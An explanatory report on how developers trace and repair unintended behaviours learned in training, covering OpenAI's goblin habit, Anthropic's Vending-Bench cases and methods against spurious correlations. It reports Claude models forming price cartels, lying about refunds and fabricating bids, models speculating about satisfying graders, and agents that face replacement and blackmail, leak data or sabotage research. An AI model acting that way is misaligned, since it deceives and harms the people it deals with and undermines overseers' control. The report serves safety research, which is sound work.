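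The habit could also spread through reused outputs. Developers often use answers that a model wrote during reinforcement learning as examples for later fine-tuning. If the reward has made goblins more common in those answers, fine-tuning on them makes the model more likely to mention goblins in general, and its next answers contain still more. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples with "goblin" or "gremlin". It also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as other tics, but most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

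This reuse might matter because, as Zhao and colleagues found, a goblin habit taught under one prompt spreads much further if the model has already learned it with no prompt. Fine-tuning on reused answers could have given OpenAI's models that earlier training, though nobody has shown that it did.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and mentions of goblins in GPT-5.4 Thinking fell. This drop is weak evidence about the cause. If all Nerdy users had switched to ordinary responses, which mentioned goblins less often, mentions would have fallen by about two thirds whether the habit came from the reward, the prompt or the users' interests.

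For later training, OpenAI removed the reward that favoured goblins and filtered out examples containing creature words. GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, so these changes came too late for it. It never had a Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did, even when the comparison excluded Nerdy. Dropping the personality removed the setting where the habit was most visible but did not undo what the training had already taught. As a stopgap, OpenAI added an instruction to Codex's prompt to suppress mentions of goblins and published a command that users could run to delete it. OpenAI's April account includes no measurements from a model trained without the reward.

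### The business training of Claude Opus 4.7

Anthropic's case involved a more harmful behaviour. Much of the public evidence comes from Vending-Bench 2, a test by the company Andon Labs in which a model starts with $500 and manages a vending machine for a simulated year. The model must find suppliers by email, negotiate with them, manage stock and set prices. Its score is its final bank balance. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, some suppliers are adversarial and the headline score averages five runs. In a competitive version, Vending-Bench Arena, several models run machines at the same location.

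Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that in these simulations, Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview had formed price cartels, lied about paying refunds and used their control of supplies to dictate a competitor's prices. Opus 4.8 still fixed prices, though less often, and the testers found no instances of the other behaviours.

According to section 6.2.5 of the Opus 4.8 system card, Opus 4.7 received training in business skills and robustness against adversarial agents that Opus 4.8 did not. Anthropic "discovered that this training inadvertently contributed to misaligned behavior including dishonesty".

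The section gives almost no detail about the mechanism. It doesn't describe the training tasks, what earned reward in them, how Anthropic discovered the connection, or how much of the dishonesty came from this training. Anthropic says it monitors how different training environments affect its models' behaviour, so it may have better evidence than it published.

At least three mechanisms would fit what it disclosed:

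- The tasks may have rewarded profit however the model made it. Lying to a supplier would then have raised the reward, which is reward misspecification.
- The rewards may have been sound, but the other agents in training may nearly always have been hostile. The examples would then not have separated "guard against cheats" from "treat everyone as an opponent".
- The training may have strengthened a ruthless persona, much as insecure code seems to strengthen malicious ones.

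The right fix depends on the mechanism. Penalising lies would fix the first problem, while the second needs honest partners added to the training. Dropping the training altogether works in all three cases, but the model then misses out on any useful skills it would have learned.

### What Opus 4.8 lost

Anthropic acknowledges that Opus 4.8 did worse in business because it was more susceptible to scammers and less able to negotiate good deals. The final balances show the size of the gap at two settings for how much the model reasons:

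| Reasoning effort | Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.8 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | $10,937 | $2,992 | −73% |
| High | $7,971 | $5,787 | −27% |

The weaknesses Andon Labs observed partly match what one would expect from losing this training. Opus 4.8 sent roughly thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7, and in one run it paid more than $9,000 for a "membership". Opus 4.7 also talked suppliers down to about half the price Opus 4.8 accepted.

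Some of Opus 4.8's other failures have less to do with hostile agents. It often left its machine mostly empty and rewrote the same strategy document about 100 times per run. In the competitive version, it did not lower the price of a Coke even after sales stopped.

The amount of reasoning accounts for part of the gap. At Max, Opus 4.8 used about five times as many reasoning tokens as it did at High or as Opus 4.7 did at Max. The testers hypothesize that this filled its working memory more often, forcing it to compress its notes and lose information each time. The 73% gap therefore probably overstates the loss from removing the training. The 27% gap is a better guide, though the two models also differ in many other ways.

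Removing the training may also have had drawbacks outside business. Opus 4.8 was somewhat more vulnerable than Opus 4.7 to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads. The commentary *Claude Opus 4.8 The System Card* suggests that removing the training was the likely reason. This is a guess, but it is plausible because practice with hostile agents could teach a model to distrust instructions from strangers.

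Some of the lost profit may not be worth recovering if Opus 4.7 earned it by deceiving others. Resistance to scams is different, since a model can refuse to pay a fraudster without lying to anyone. Anthropic said it was working on training that would improve business skills while keeping the model's behaviour ethical.

The improvement in Opus 4.8 may also have been narrower than it looked. Andon Labs found that when the model refused to do something unethical, it seemed to do so from fear of the consequences, whereas earlier models such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 had often given ethical reasons. In one run, Opus 4.8 decided against fixing prices because it was risky and probably against the rules. Good results in the simulation therefore don't show whether a model is being honest or just avoiding punishment.

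### The behaviour returned in later models

Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, was a partial step back from Opus 4.8, with behaviour resembling traits of Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview that had not been visible in Opus 4.8. Anthropic reports that Fable 5 falsely told a supplier that a competing distributor had quoted lower prices, and that it planned to make a competitor dependent on it for supplies to control the competitor's pricing. The instructions in the competitive simulation do encourage ruthlessness, with a warning that only the most profitable agents will continue operating and the others will be shut down. But Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 competed against Fable 5 in the same simulation, and only Fable 5 initiated price collusion.

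In a separate set of business simulations, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) counted price-fixing cartels in 9 of Fable 5's 12 runs and in 4 of Opus 4.8's 12. With so few runs, a gap at least this large would appear about one time in ten even if both models formed cartels equally often. Fable 5 also reasoned differently about its conduct, which is harder to attribute to chance. More than any other model the company had tested, it described an action as wrong and then found a justification for taking it.

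These traits returned in Fable 5, which limits what we can conclude from Opus 4.8. Fable 5's system card does not name a training cause for them. If Fable 5 did not receive the old business training, something else can produce the same behaviour, and removing that training may not be the only reason Opus 4.8 behaved better. If Fable 5 did receive similar training, its behaviour supports the original diagnosis.

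Misconduct doesn't reliably lead to profit in these simulations either. Andon Labs found that Fable 5 earned less than Opus 4.7 at every level of reasoning effort. In the competitive version, Fable 5 finished behind GPT-5.5, which never accepted an invitation to fix prices. So Opus 4.8's drop in profit doesn't show that a model has to join cartels to succeed in business.

A model can do well on average across many situations and still behave badly in one of them, so a developer should retest in the setting where the problem first appeared. Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, is an example. Anthropic called it the company's most aligned model to date, based on its own automated audit of a wide range of situations. A few days later, TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reported that the model had fabricated bids from suppliers in the vending simulation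 while setting a record with an average final balance of $11,182.

### A procedure for tracing a behaviour

The two cases suggest a general procedure in six steps. Each company published evidence for a different part of it.

| Step | OpenAI and the goblins | Anthropic and Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Locate the behaviour | The Nerdy personality | Simulated business |
| Compare cases with and without it | Answers to the same tasks | Not published |
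| Find the training signal | The Nerdy reward | Business and adversarial training |
| Remove it | Removed for later models | Removed for Opus 4.8 |
| Retest | Not published | No deception found in the simulation |
| Measure what was lost | Not published | More losses to scams, weaker negotiation |

To trace a behaviour to its source, the developer needs a way to measure it and should compare rates rather than raw counts. Mentions of goblins are easy to count, but measuring dishonesty usually requires a judge, and if the judge changes between two model versions, the behaviour can appear to change when it hasn't. Measuring several versions also helps, because finding the one in which the behaviour first increased narrows down which changes in training could be responsible.

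The comparison should hold the task constant, as OpenAI's did. If an investigator compared all dishonest answers with all honest ones, the dishonest answers might simply come from harder tasks or more hostile conversations.

The developer looks for the signal by checking whether each reward gives the behaviour a higher score and whether each dataset contains examples of it. There may be far too much material for people to read. For Opus 4.8, Anthropic had an AI system summarise several hundred thousand records of reinforcement learning and rate how surprising or concerning each one was. Researchers then reviewed the summaries and related records, and found that in roughly 0.1% of training episodes the model speculated about how to satisfy a grader in ways that departed from the task's purpose. For Opus 5, Anthropic extended the review to about 1.5 million episodes from thousands of training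 environments.

Such a search can miss the cause if the individual examples look harmless, as the old bird names did. It can also flag rewards that had no effect. If a developer tests 100 unrelated rewards and flags any result that would occur by chance 5% of the time, they will flag about five of them. The developer therefore still has to remove a flagged reward and retrain to check whether it caused the behaviour.

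Removing a suspect training signal has to include removing anything derived from it. If OpenAI had deleted the Nerdy reward but kept the old answers in its fine-tuning data, the model could have kept learning the habit from them. Filters can also remove too much. A filter that removed every example that mentioned a frog would mostly have discarded good data, because most of those mentions were legitimate.

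When retesting, developers should repeat the measurement that first revealed the behaviour, then test more widely in case the behaviour now appears in other situations. The last step, measuring what was lost, requires testing the skills the removed training was meant to teach. Without these tests, a developer could mistake a model that has become less capable of deception for one that has become more honest.

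### What would count as causal proof

A comparison between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 can't isolate the effect of one part of training, because the two models differ in others as well. Proof requires models that differ only in the suspect part:

effect = average rate with the suspect training − average rate without it.

The averages should cover several training runs with different random seeds, because side effects vary between runs. Suppose a developer trains five models with the suspect reward and five without it, and all five with the reward mention goblins more often than any of the others. If the reward made no difference, this result would have a 1 in 252 chance of occurring, because there are 252 ways to choose five models out of ten. With three models of each kind, the chance would be 1 in 20.

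Two further tests strengthen the case. In one, the developer removes an unrelated part of the training that is about as large as the suspect part. If the behaviour falls just as much, removing almost anything reduces it. In the other, the developer adds the suspect part to a model that never had it and checks whether the behaviour appears. It also helps to vary the amount of the suspect part, as Zech and colleagues did in their X-ray experiment.

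Even a well-run experiment may not give a single answer to how much of the behaviour one cause produced. OpenAI's account has two possible causes, the Nerdy reward and the reuse of earlier models' answers. Testing both would take four kinds of model. With invented numbers, the mentions of goblins per 100,000 responses might be:

| | Without reused answers | With reused answers |
|---|---|---|
| Without the Nerdy reward | 2 | 3 |
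| With the Nerdy reward | 6 | 15 |

The reward alone adds 4 mentions, and reusing answers alone adds 1. Together they add 13, so the other 8 come from the combination. Removing the reward would cut mentions by 12 if the developer kept reusing answers, but by only 4 if it had already stopped. Similarly, Anthropic's statement that business training "contributed" to dishonesty doesn't establish how much removing that training would reduce dishonesty, because that depends on what else is in the training.

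Retraining a frontier model from scratch several times would be extremely expensive. A cheaper design starts from a copy of the model saved just before the suspect stage and repeats only the later training, with and without the suspect part. This can't detect a cause that acted earlier, such as goblins in the examples used to train the saved copy. Another option is to run the experiment on small models. But surprising side effects often differ between models, so even if a small model shows no effect, the same training could still cause one in a large model.

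## Using counterexamples and training objectives to favour the intended rule

Training examples can all be labelled correctly and still fit both the intended rule and an unintended one. Removing a faulty reward or dataset doesn't help in that case, so the developer has to make training favour the intended rule, either by adding counterexamples or by changing the training objective. Researchers developed most of these methods for classifiers, but some also work for agents trained by reward.

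### How far one counterexample shifts the odds

Suppose the mail sorter initially favours the sender rule over the content rule by 9 to 1, and 95% of labels are correct. The company adds an urgent message from a junior employee, labelled "urgent". Under the content rule, that label has a probability of 0.95. Under the sender rule it must be a mistake, so its probability is only 0.05. Bayes' rule gives

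P(content rule | data) / P(sender rule | data) = (1/9) × (0.95 / 0.05) ≈ 2.1.

One counterexample shifts the odds to about 2 to 1 in favour of the content rule. A second multiplies the odds by 19 again, to about 40 to 1. Each counterexample is weaker evidence when the labels are less reliable. If only 70% of labels were correct, it would take seven counterexamples to reach about 40 to 1.

The company needs both kinds of missing message, because urgent mail from junior employees doesn't count against the rule "urgent content or a manager".

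Real networks usually need many more than two counterexamples, because they can keep the sender rule and memorise the exceptions. The description-length account from earlier gives a rough estimate of how many. Picking out one message among 1,000 takes about 10 bits. If the content rule takes 1,000 more bits to describe than the sender rule, the sender rule plus a list of exceptions is the shorter description until there are about 100 exceptions.

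Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, observed such memorisation in image classifiers. They trained one network to detect cancer in tissue images, using data with only eight examples of each kind that broke the link between cancer and hospital. The network classified all of these correctly, but only 9.2% of new images of the kind it handled worst. Varied counterexamples are harder to memorise than near-copies, so 20 messages from 20 employees should help more than 20 from one employee.

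Counterexamples work for agents too, as the CoinRun levels with randomly placed coins showed, and they don't always have to cover every situation. When Shah and colleagues spread the coins over only the last fifth of each level, the agent learned to collect coins anywhere. But the maze agents kept heading for the corner unless the cheese had appeared across quite a large region in training.

### Why a high average can hide the failure

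Suppose the company now has 980 ordinary messages and 20 counterexamples. The table compares the sender rule with a content rule that the sorter has learned imperfectly.

| Rule | 980 ordinary messages | 20 counterexamples | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sender rule | 100% | 0% | 98% |
| Imperfect content rule | 95% | 95% | 95% |

Ordinary training minimises the average loss, so it tends to favour the sender rule here. A developer who picks the model with the best overall accuracy also tends to favour this unintended rule.

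One remedy is to count each counterexample 49 times, so that the counterexamples together carry as much weight as the other messages. The sender rule then scores 50%, while the content rule still scores 95%. But if a network has memorised the 20 counterexamples, its loss on them is close to zero, and multiplying that loss by 49 changes almost nothing.

### Training for the worst group

A stricter remedy replaces the average with the worst case. The developer divides the training data into groups, one for each combination of label and spurious feature, such as "urgent, from other staff". Training then looks for

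min over models θ of [ max over groups g of E_g[ℓ(θ; x, y)] ].

Here ℓ is the loss on one example and E_g is its average over group g. The formula selects the model with the lowest loss on its worst group. In practice, the algorithm trains on all groups but gives more weight to those with high losses.

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues tested this on three tasks in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019). In Waterbirds, the model classifies birds as waterbirds or landbirds, and most of them appear against a matching background. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. In CelebA, the model classifies whether a celebrity's hair is blond, which correlates with gender. In MultiNLI, it classifies whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and words such as "never" correlate with contradiction.

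At first the method barely helped on two of the tasks. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy was 41.1% with or without it. The networks had fitted nearly every training example, including the rare ones, so no group had a high loss for the method to reduce. The researchers then stopped training early, before the networks could fit every example.

| Task | Ordinary training: average | Ordinary training: worst group | Worst-group training, stopped early: average | Worst-group training, stopped early: worst group |
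|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 97.3% | 60.0% | 93.2% | 86.0% |
| CelebA | 94.8% | 41.1% | 91.8% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI | 82.5% | 65.7% | 81.4% | 77.7% |

Worst-group accuracy rose by 12 to 47 points, while average accuracy fell by 1 to 4 points. Early stopping alone was not enough. When the researchers stopped ordinary training early, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell to 6.7%. When a network can't fit every example, minimising the average loss leads it to get the rare ones wrong.

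Newer studies still use the method as a baseline. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) lists its worst-group accuracy as 90.6% on Waterbirds and 89.3% on CelebA. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) lists 74.5% on CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays. The method's main weakness is that someone has to know the spurious feature and label it for every training example. Every group must also contain some examples.

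### Retraining only the last layer

A network that relies on a spurious feature may still have learned the intended one. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, trained a network on a version of Waterbirds with no counterexamples. Its worst-group accuracy was 38.4%. This rose to 94% when they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey, so the network could recognise the birds but gave the background too much weight.

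That weighting happens largely in the last layer, which combines the features that earlier layers have extracted. As a simplified example, let each feature be +1 for water and −1 for land, and let

score = 1 × bird + 3 × background.

For a waterbird on land, the bird adds 1 to the score and the background subtracts 3, so the total is −2 and the network classifies the image as a landbird. Retraining only the last layer on a small set in which each type of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds fixes this. The background doesn't help predict the label in that set, so its weight shrinks and the network relies mainly on the bird.

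This takes little time or computation, but it can't supply a feature the network never learned. The network in the Waterbirds experiment had been pretrained on ImageNet, which probably helped it to recognise birds. Kirichenko and colleagues also tested networks without pretraining on paired pictures like those described earlier, with a simple digit above a harder image. The method could usually recover the harder feature, but not reliably when the digit predicted every label and the harder image was a photograph of a car or truck. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) found in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* that the method can raise worst-group accuracy on medical data, but that the retrained models remain susceptible to spurious features.

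### Looking for a rule that works equally well everywhere

Invariant risk minimisation uses differences between data sources instead of group labels. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the idea with photographs of cows, 80% taken in green pastures in one country and 90% in another. The link between cows and grass differs between the two countries, but cows have the same shape in both. A developer who shuffles the two collections together loses this information.

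The practical version of the method minimises

Σ_e [ R_e(Φ) + λ × ‖∇_w R_e(w·Φ)‖² ], with the gradient taken at w = 1.

Φ is the model, R_e is its average loss on source e, and w is a number that multiplies its output. The second term measures whether the loss on that source would change if the model became slightly more or less confident. The constant λ sets the weight of this penalty.

In their main experiment, a network had to tell low digits from high ones. The researchers deliberately made a quarter of the labels wrong, so shape predicted the label 75% of the time in both training sources. Colour predicted it 80% of the time in one source and 90% in the other. A network that uses colour should therefore be more confident in the second source than in the first, so no single level of confidence suits both and the penalty stays above zero. A network that uses shape can avoid the penalty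 because the same level of confidence is right for both sources.

In the test data, colour indicated the wrong label 90% of the time. Ordinary training achieved 17.1% accuracy and invariant risk minimisation achieved 66.9%, not far below the 73.0% of a network given the digits in greyscale.

The method can work only if the spurious link differs between sources. If managers wrote all the urgent mail at two offices, the sender rule would be just as stable as the content rule. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) proves that a model can almost satisfy the penalty and match the ideal rule on nearly all the training data, yet behave like an ordinarily trained model on inputs far enough from that data. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* shows that the practical version of the method can miss the stable rule even on very simple problems and do worse than ordinary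 training. Anyone who uses the method should therefore compare it with ordinary training by testing both models on data from a source left out of training.

### Learning several rules and asking a person

The original mail archive has no counterexamples, so neither worst-group training nor last-layer retraining can be used with that archive alone. Another approach is to learn several rules that fit the data and ask a person to choose between them.

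Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, call their version DivDis. It needs unlabelled examples from the new situation, such as this month's mail. A network with two outputs, called heads, then trains on

total loss = errors of both heads on the labelled data + λ × dependence between the heads on the new data.

Dependence here means mutual information, which is zero when one head's answer does not help predict the other's. The researchers did not simply reward disagreement, because a head that always gave the opposite answer would still rely on the same feature. After training, a person labels a few of the new examples on which the heads differ most, and the developer keeps the head that got more of them right.

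On a version of Waterbirds with no counterexamples, DivDis reached a worst-group accuracy of 82.4% with 16 such labels, while an ordinary pair of networks reached 34.8%. DivDis reached only 55.0% on the standard CelebA data.

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) applied a similar method, called ACE, to an agent in the game CoinRun. The agent trained on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, then explored 50 levels where the coin was elsewhere and it received no reward. ACE used the images from these new levels to produce two guesses at the reward: reaching the right-hand side and getting the coin. A person could choose between them by looking at one picture of each. The agent then trained on the new levels with the chosen guess as its reward.

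| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Simple program that always goes right | 55.50% |
| Ordinary trained agent | 59.13% |
| ACE, pursuing both guesses equally | 65.42% |
| ACE, after one human choice | 71.70% |

A single human choice raised the score further above the simple program's than the ordinary agent's entire training did. But the evidence covers only one game, and the algorithm was proprietary to the company where several of the researchers worked. The study also included no agent trained with real rewards on the new levels, so it is unclear how many of the remaining misses came from a wrong goal and how many from difficult levels.

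A later paper, *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025), describes more of the ACE method and compares it with two others, DivDis and D-BAT. The tests varied the share of new examples on which the rival rules disagree. DivDis performed best when this share was 50%, and D-BAT when it was 100%. ACE lets the user set a minimum share. With the minimum at 10%, it beat the other two methods when the true share was 10%. With the minimum at 50%, it beat them at shares of 50% and above but did poorly below that. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* likewise finds that such methods are highly sensitive to the mix of unlabelled data.

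For the mail sorter, the sender and content rules disagree on 200 of the 1,000 new messages, or 20%. A minimum of 10% would suit this mail, but 50% would push the heads to disagree about messages on which the two rules agree. The company doesn't know the true share in advance. Daniels and colleagues suggest trying several minimums and keeping the highest one that doesn't noticeably worsen the loss on held-out data, but they admit that their threshold for a noticeable worsening is somewhat ad hoc.

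### What works with only a handful of counterexamples

Delzer and Bender's comparison resembles the example of 980 ordinary messages and 20 counterexamples. Four of their datasets had versions with 1,000 images, of which 980 followed the spurious pattern and 20 broke it, with 16 of those 20 available for training. A fifth dataset, of ovarian follicles, was less extreme, with 93 training images in its smallest group. The table gives worst-group accuracy on new images.

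| Task (spurious feature) | No repair | Last-layer retraining | Worst-group training | Generated counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a square | 1.8% | 4.8% | 50.3% | 88.3% |
| Smiling (watermark) | 7.3% | 34.1% | 4.8% | 51.2% |
| Blond hair (gender) | 38.2% | 35.8% | 39.4% | 52.1% |
| Cancer in tissue (hospital) | 9.2% | 23.0% | 53.9% | 45.9% |
| Follicle stage (size) | 48.1% | 70.8% | 66.7% | 66.7% |

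The last column covers a method called counterfactual knowledge distillation. A generative model alters each image just enough to change the classifier's answer, and a teacher judges whether the correct answer has changed too. If only the watermark has changed, for example, the person is still smiling, so the method adds the altered image to the training data with its original label. It can therefore create counterexamples even when the original data contain none.

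Its results were the most consistent, but Bender helped to invent the method, and the teacher in these experiments was a network trained on balanced data. A human expert might be slower or less accurate. On another version of the tissue data, worst-group accuracy fell from 42.1% to 36.2%. A different method, which penalises a network for responding to an internal direction associated with the spurious feature, did best on the tissue images in the table, at 68.7%.

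The comparison also put the two older methods at a disadvantage. Delzer and Bender applied worst-group training to networks that had already learned the wrong rule, and they retrained the last layer on old training images instead of new ones. Last-layer retraining had eight images per group in the first four tasks and 93 in the follicle task, where it did best. It is therefore a reasonable choice with around a hundred examples per group, but not with eight.

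Scarce counterexamples also make it hard to tell whether a repair has worked. Each rare group had only two images in the validation set, which the researchers used to choose between versions of a model. Accuracy on two images can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, so the choice often depended on luck. A developer with 20 counterexamples may do better to spend the next day looking for more of them instead of comparing algorithms.

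The right repair depends mostly on what the developer already has:

| Situation | Repair to try first |
|---|---|
| The missing cases are easy to find or write | Add counterexamples of every missing kind |
| Every training example has a group label and no group is tiny | Worst-group training, stopped early |
| The model is already trained and a balanced set is available | Last-layer retraining |
| The spurious link varies between known sources | Invariant risk minimisation, checked against ordinary training |
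| There are no counterexamples, but plenty of unlabelled new data | Learn several rules and ask a person |
| Counterexamples are rare, but an expert can judge altered images | Generated counterexamples |

The mail company is in the first situation. If it labels 100 randomly chosen new messages, about 20 will be counterexamples, roughly ten of each kind.

### When nobody knows the spurious feature

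If a cross-tabulation audit misses the feature that matters, the developer can't label groups by it. Researchers present many methods as working without group labels, but most still need a few. Just Train Twice, a well-known example, trains a first model, treats the examples that model gets wrong as members of rare groups, and gives them more weight when training a second model. Lee and colleagues cite its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds as 86.7% when researchers chose its settings using labelled groups, and 62.5% when they used average accuracy instead. On CelebA, it fell from 81.1% to 40.6%. The drop was much smaller for DivDis, from 85.6% to 81.0% on Waterbirds, and its accuracy on CelebA stayed at 55.0%.

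Newer methods reduce the need for group labels but don't remove it. *ProME* (2026) trains its main network without group labels but uses a labelled validation set to repair the classifier and choose the final version. *Learning the Robustness Mechanism with Bilevel Optimization* (2026) uses group labels for 3% to 15% of the validation data. This saves a lot of labelling, but someone still has to know which feature to label.

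Other methods try to discover the groups automatically. The method in *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) performed about as well as methods with labelled validation data on Waterbirds and two other benchmarks, but worse on a fourth. Delzer and Bender had less success with a tool that clusters heat maps of the pixels a network relies on. It separated light from dark backgrounds almost perfectly but found no usable groups for gender in the hair-colour task. It often sorted those images by background colour instead, and sorted some tissue images by a black bar across the picture. Both features may have correlated with the labels by chance in such small datasets, so the tool may have found real rival rules that the researchers had not planned.

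*Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (2025) found that grouping training data by the feature that was actually spurious generally improved performance on unbiased data, while other groupings generally made it worse. A developer who only suspects that a feature is spurious should therefore test this on new cases before training on groups based on it.

Learning several rules is better suited to this problem, because a person can label a message as urgent without knowing why the heads disagree about it. But Daniels and colleagues warn that the heads may disagree over something unrelated to the task. Both heads could then apply the same wrong rule to the cases that matter, and the person's labels would not reveal it.

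## Shaping what a language model infers from its fine-tuning data

A developer can change what a language model learns from a set of examples without adding counterexamples. The developer can first train the model on documents that explain the examples, put better reasons in the answers, add an instruction to the prompts, or alter the model's internal activity during training. The clearest demonstration uses opinions about cheese.

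### Two values from the same cheese preferences

In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two copies of Llama 3.1-8B, a small open model, on identical conversations in which an assistant says which cheeses it prefers, such as cream cheese over Brie. At least three rules fit these conversations: the assistant may value cheap and accessible things, value American things, or simply like certain cheeses.

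The two copies differed only in an earlier stage of training, called midtraining because it comes between pretraining and fine-tuning. The researchers wrote two model specs, which are documents in which a developer describes how its model should behave (Claude's constitution is one). One spec explained the cheese preferences by affordability and the other by attachment to America. The researchers then trained each copy on varied synthetic documents discussing one of the specs.

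After fine-tuning, the first copy preferred more affordable options in art, transport and fashion, and the second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Copies that went through midtraining but weren't trained on the cheese conversations showed these values less strongly. In terms of Bayes' rule, the conversations were equally likely under both values, so the value each copy learned depended on the prior, which midtraining had changed.

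Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, repeated the experiment on six models. They wanted to know how much of the change appears only when a model gets both the documents and the conversations:

combined effect = both − conversations only − documents only + neither.

Suppose a model picks the affordable option 40% of the time when trained on neither the cheese conversations nor the documents, 45% with the conversations alone, 50% with the documents alone, and 70% with both. The combined effect is 70 − 45 − 50 + 40 = 15 points, or 0.15. If the documents alone had taken the model to 65%, the combined effect would be zero, because the documents would have taught the value without help from the conversations.

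| Model | Affordability | America |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | −0.040 | +0.160 |
| Gemma | +0.115 | +0.043 |
| OLMo | −0.008 | +0.092 |
| Qwen | −0.025 | +0.020 |
| Mistral Nemo | +0.199 | +0.010 |
| Granite | +0.084 | +0.062 |

Seven of the 12 effects are statistically distinguishable from zero, one of them only marginally. The replication used one training run per case and relied on reconstructions of some of the data and scoring, so a null result in one model means little. Together, the results suggest that the effect is real but small and inconsistent in models like these.

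### Safety tests and conflicting examples

Li and colleagues also tried midtraining on a more serious problem. In their safety tests, an AI agent handling a company's email discovers that it may be replaced. It can try to prevent this through harmful actions, such as leaking confidential data or endangering an employee. The spec explained how fear of being shut down can distort judgement and why an AI that knows little about its situation should distrust the idea that the end justifies the means. The fine-tuning data contained only short conversations, with no email or tools.

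| Training | Qwen2.5-32B: harmful actions | Qwen3-32B: harmful actions |
|---|---|---|
| Neither documents nor conversations | 68% | 54% |
| Conversations with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then the same kind of conversations | 5% | 7% |

Baines and colleagues tested the released models themselves and measured 3.3% and 10.7% for the last row, so this result holds up better than the one about cheese.

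The documents came to 41 million tokens. Midtraining on them let the models reach the same level of safety with 10 to 60 times fewer conversations. But with the largest sets of conversations containing written reasoning, Qwen3-32B came close to zero even without the documents. Midtraining therefore seems to help most when good examples are scarce.

The effect of midtraining also depends on the later fine-tuning examples not contradicting it. Baines and colleagues invented a task in which an AI clerk assigns crews to trading voyages. The clerk can follow a charter, which has rules about qualifications and whose turn it is, or it can pick the cheapest crew. They midtrained GLM-4.5-Air, a model with 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens about clerks who follow the charter. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which the crew chosen under the charter was also the cheapest. On new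 cases where the two differed, the model followed the charter 90% of the time.

Next, they replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with cases in which the clerk violated the charter by choosing the cheapest crew. The resulting model followed the charter only 13% of the time. The reverse experiment had a weaker effect. A model midtrained on profit-seeking clerks chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time, and this fell to 46% when 2% of its examples favoured the charter.

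A prior determines which rule a model learns only while the rules fit the data equally well, and 164 counterexamples were enough to make one rule fit better. A few counterexamples can therefore undo midtraining, just as they can repair a mail sorter. The change was also hard to notice in conversation, because the model could still recall the charter and endorsed it about as often as before.

In the email tests, conflicting examples reduced the benefit of midtraining more gradually. When 2% of the conversations showed the opposite of the spec, harmful actions by the midtrained Qwen2.5 model rose from 6% to 31%, compared with 65% for a model without the documents. At 20%, the midtrained model took harmful actions as often as the original model.

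Midtraining also gave weak results for rules that fine-tuning never demonstrated. Two of the charter's seven clauses appeared in the documents but not in the fine-tuning examples. GLM-4.5-Air followed these two clauses 53% of the time, compared with 19% without the documents. A smaller Gemma model followed them 37% of the time, compared with 26% without the documents.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) reported another negative result. The company trained a model similar to o4-mini on 340 million tokens of stories and articles about AI systems behaving well, and a second copy on documents about AI systems behaving badly. After reasoning training, the two copies did not differ consistently in realistic conversations or agent tasks. The result counts against only this kind of midtraining, because the documents described fictional choices instead of explaining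 a spec, and OpenAI deliberately left out the safety fine-tuning that Li and colleagues' documents were meant to guide.

### Better reasons for the same safe actions

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) describe how Anthropic dealt with similar behaviour in its own models. In three tests, Claude Sonnet 4 had the chance to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime, and it did so 22% of the time on average. They concluded that the main cause was a gap in the model's safety training, which consisted nearly all of chats without tools and so didn't settle how an agent with tools should act.

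The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 scenarios much like the tests, keeping only the answers in which the assistant declined to do harm. This reduced the rate only to 15%. They then generated new answers with an extra instruction, such as to be open about uncertainty and oppose deception, and deleted the instruction before training. In these answers, the assistant acted just as safely as before but discussed its ethical obligations more fully. Training on them reduced the rate to about 3%.

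The published extracts show that the first set of answers also contained some reasoning, so the experiment is evidence that better reasons help. Some summaries overstate the contrast by describing it as actions without reasons against actions with reasons.

A third dataset was much less like the tests. In it, a user facing an ethical dilemma asks for advice, and the assistant has no decision of its own to make.

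| Training data | Tokens | Harmful actions |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 0 | 22% |
| Scenarios like the tests, safe actions | 30 million | 15% |
| The same kind of scenarios, fuller reasons | about 29 million | about 3% |
| More scenarios with fuller reasons | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Difficult advice | 3 million | about 1% |

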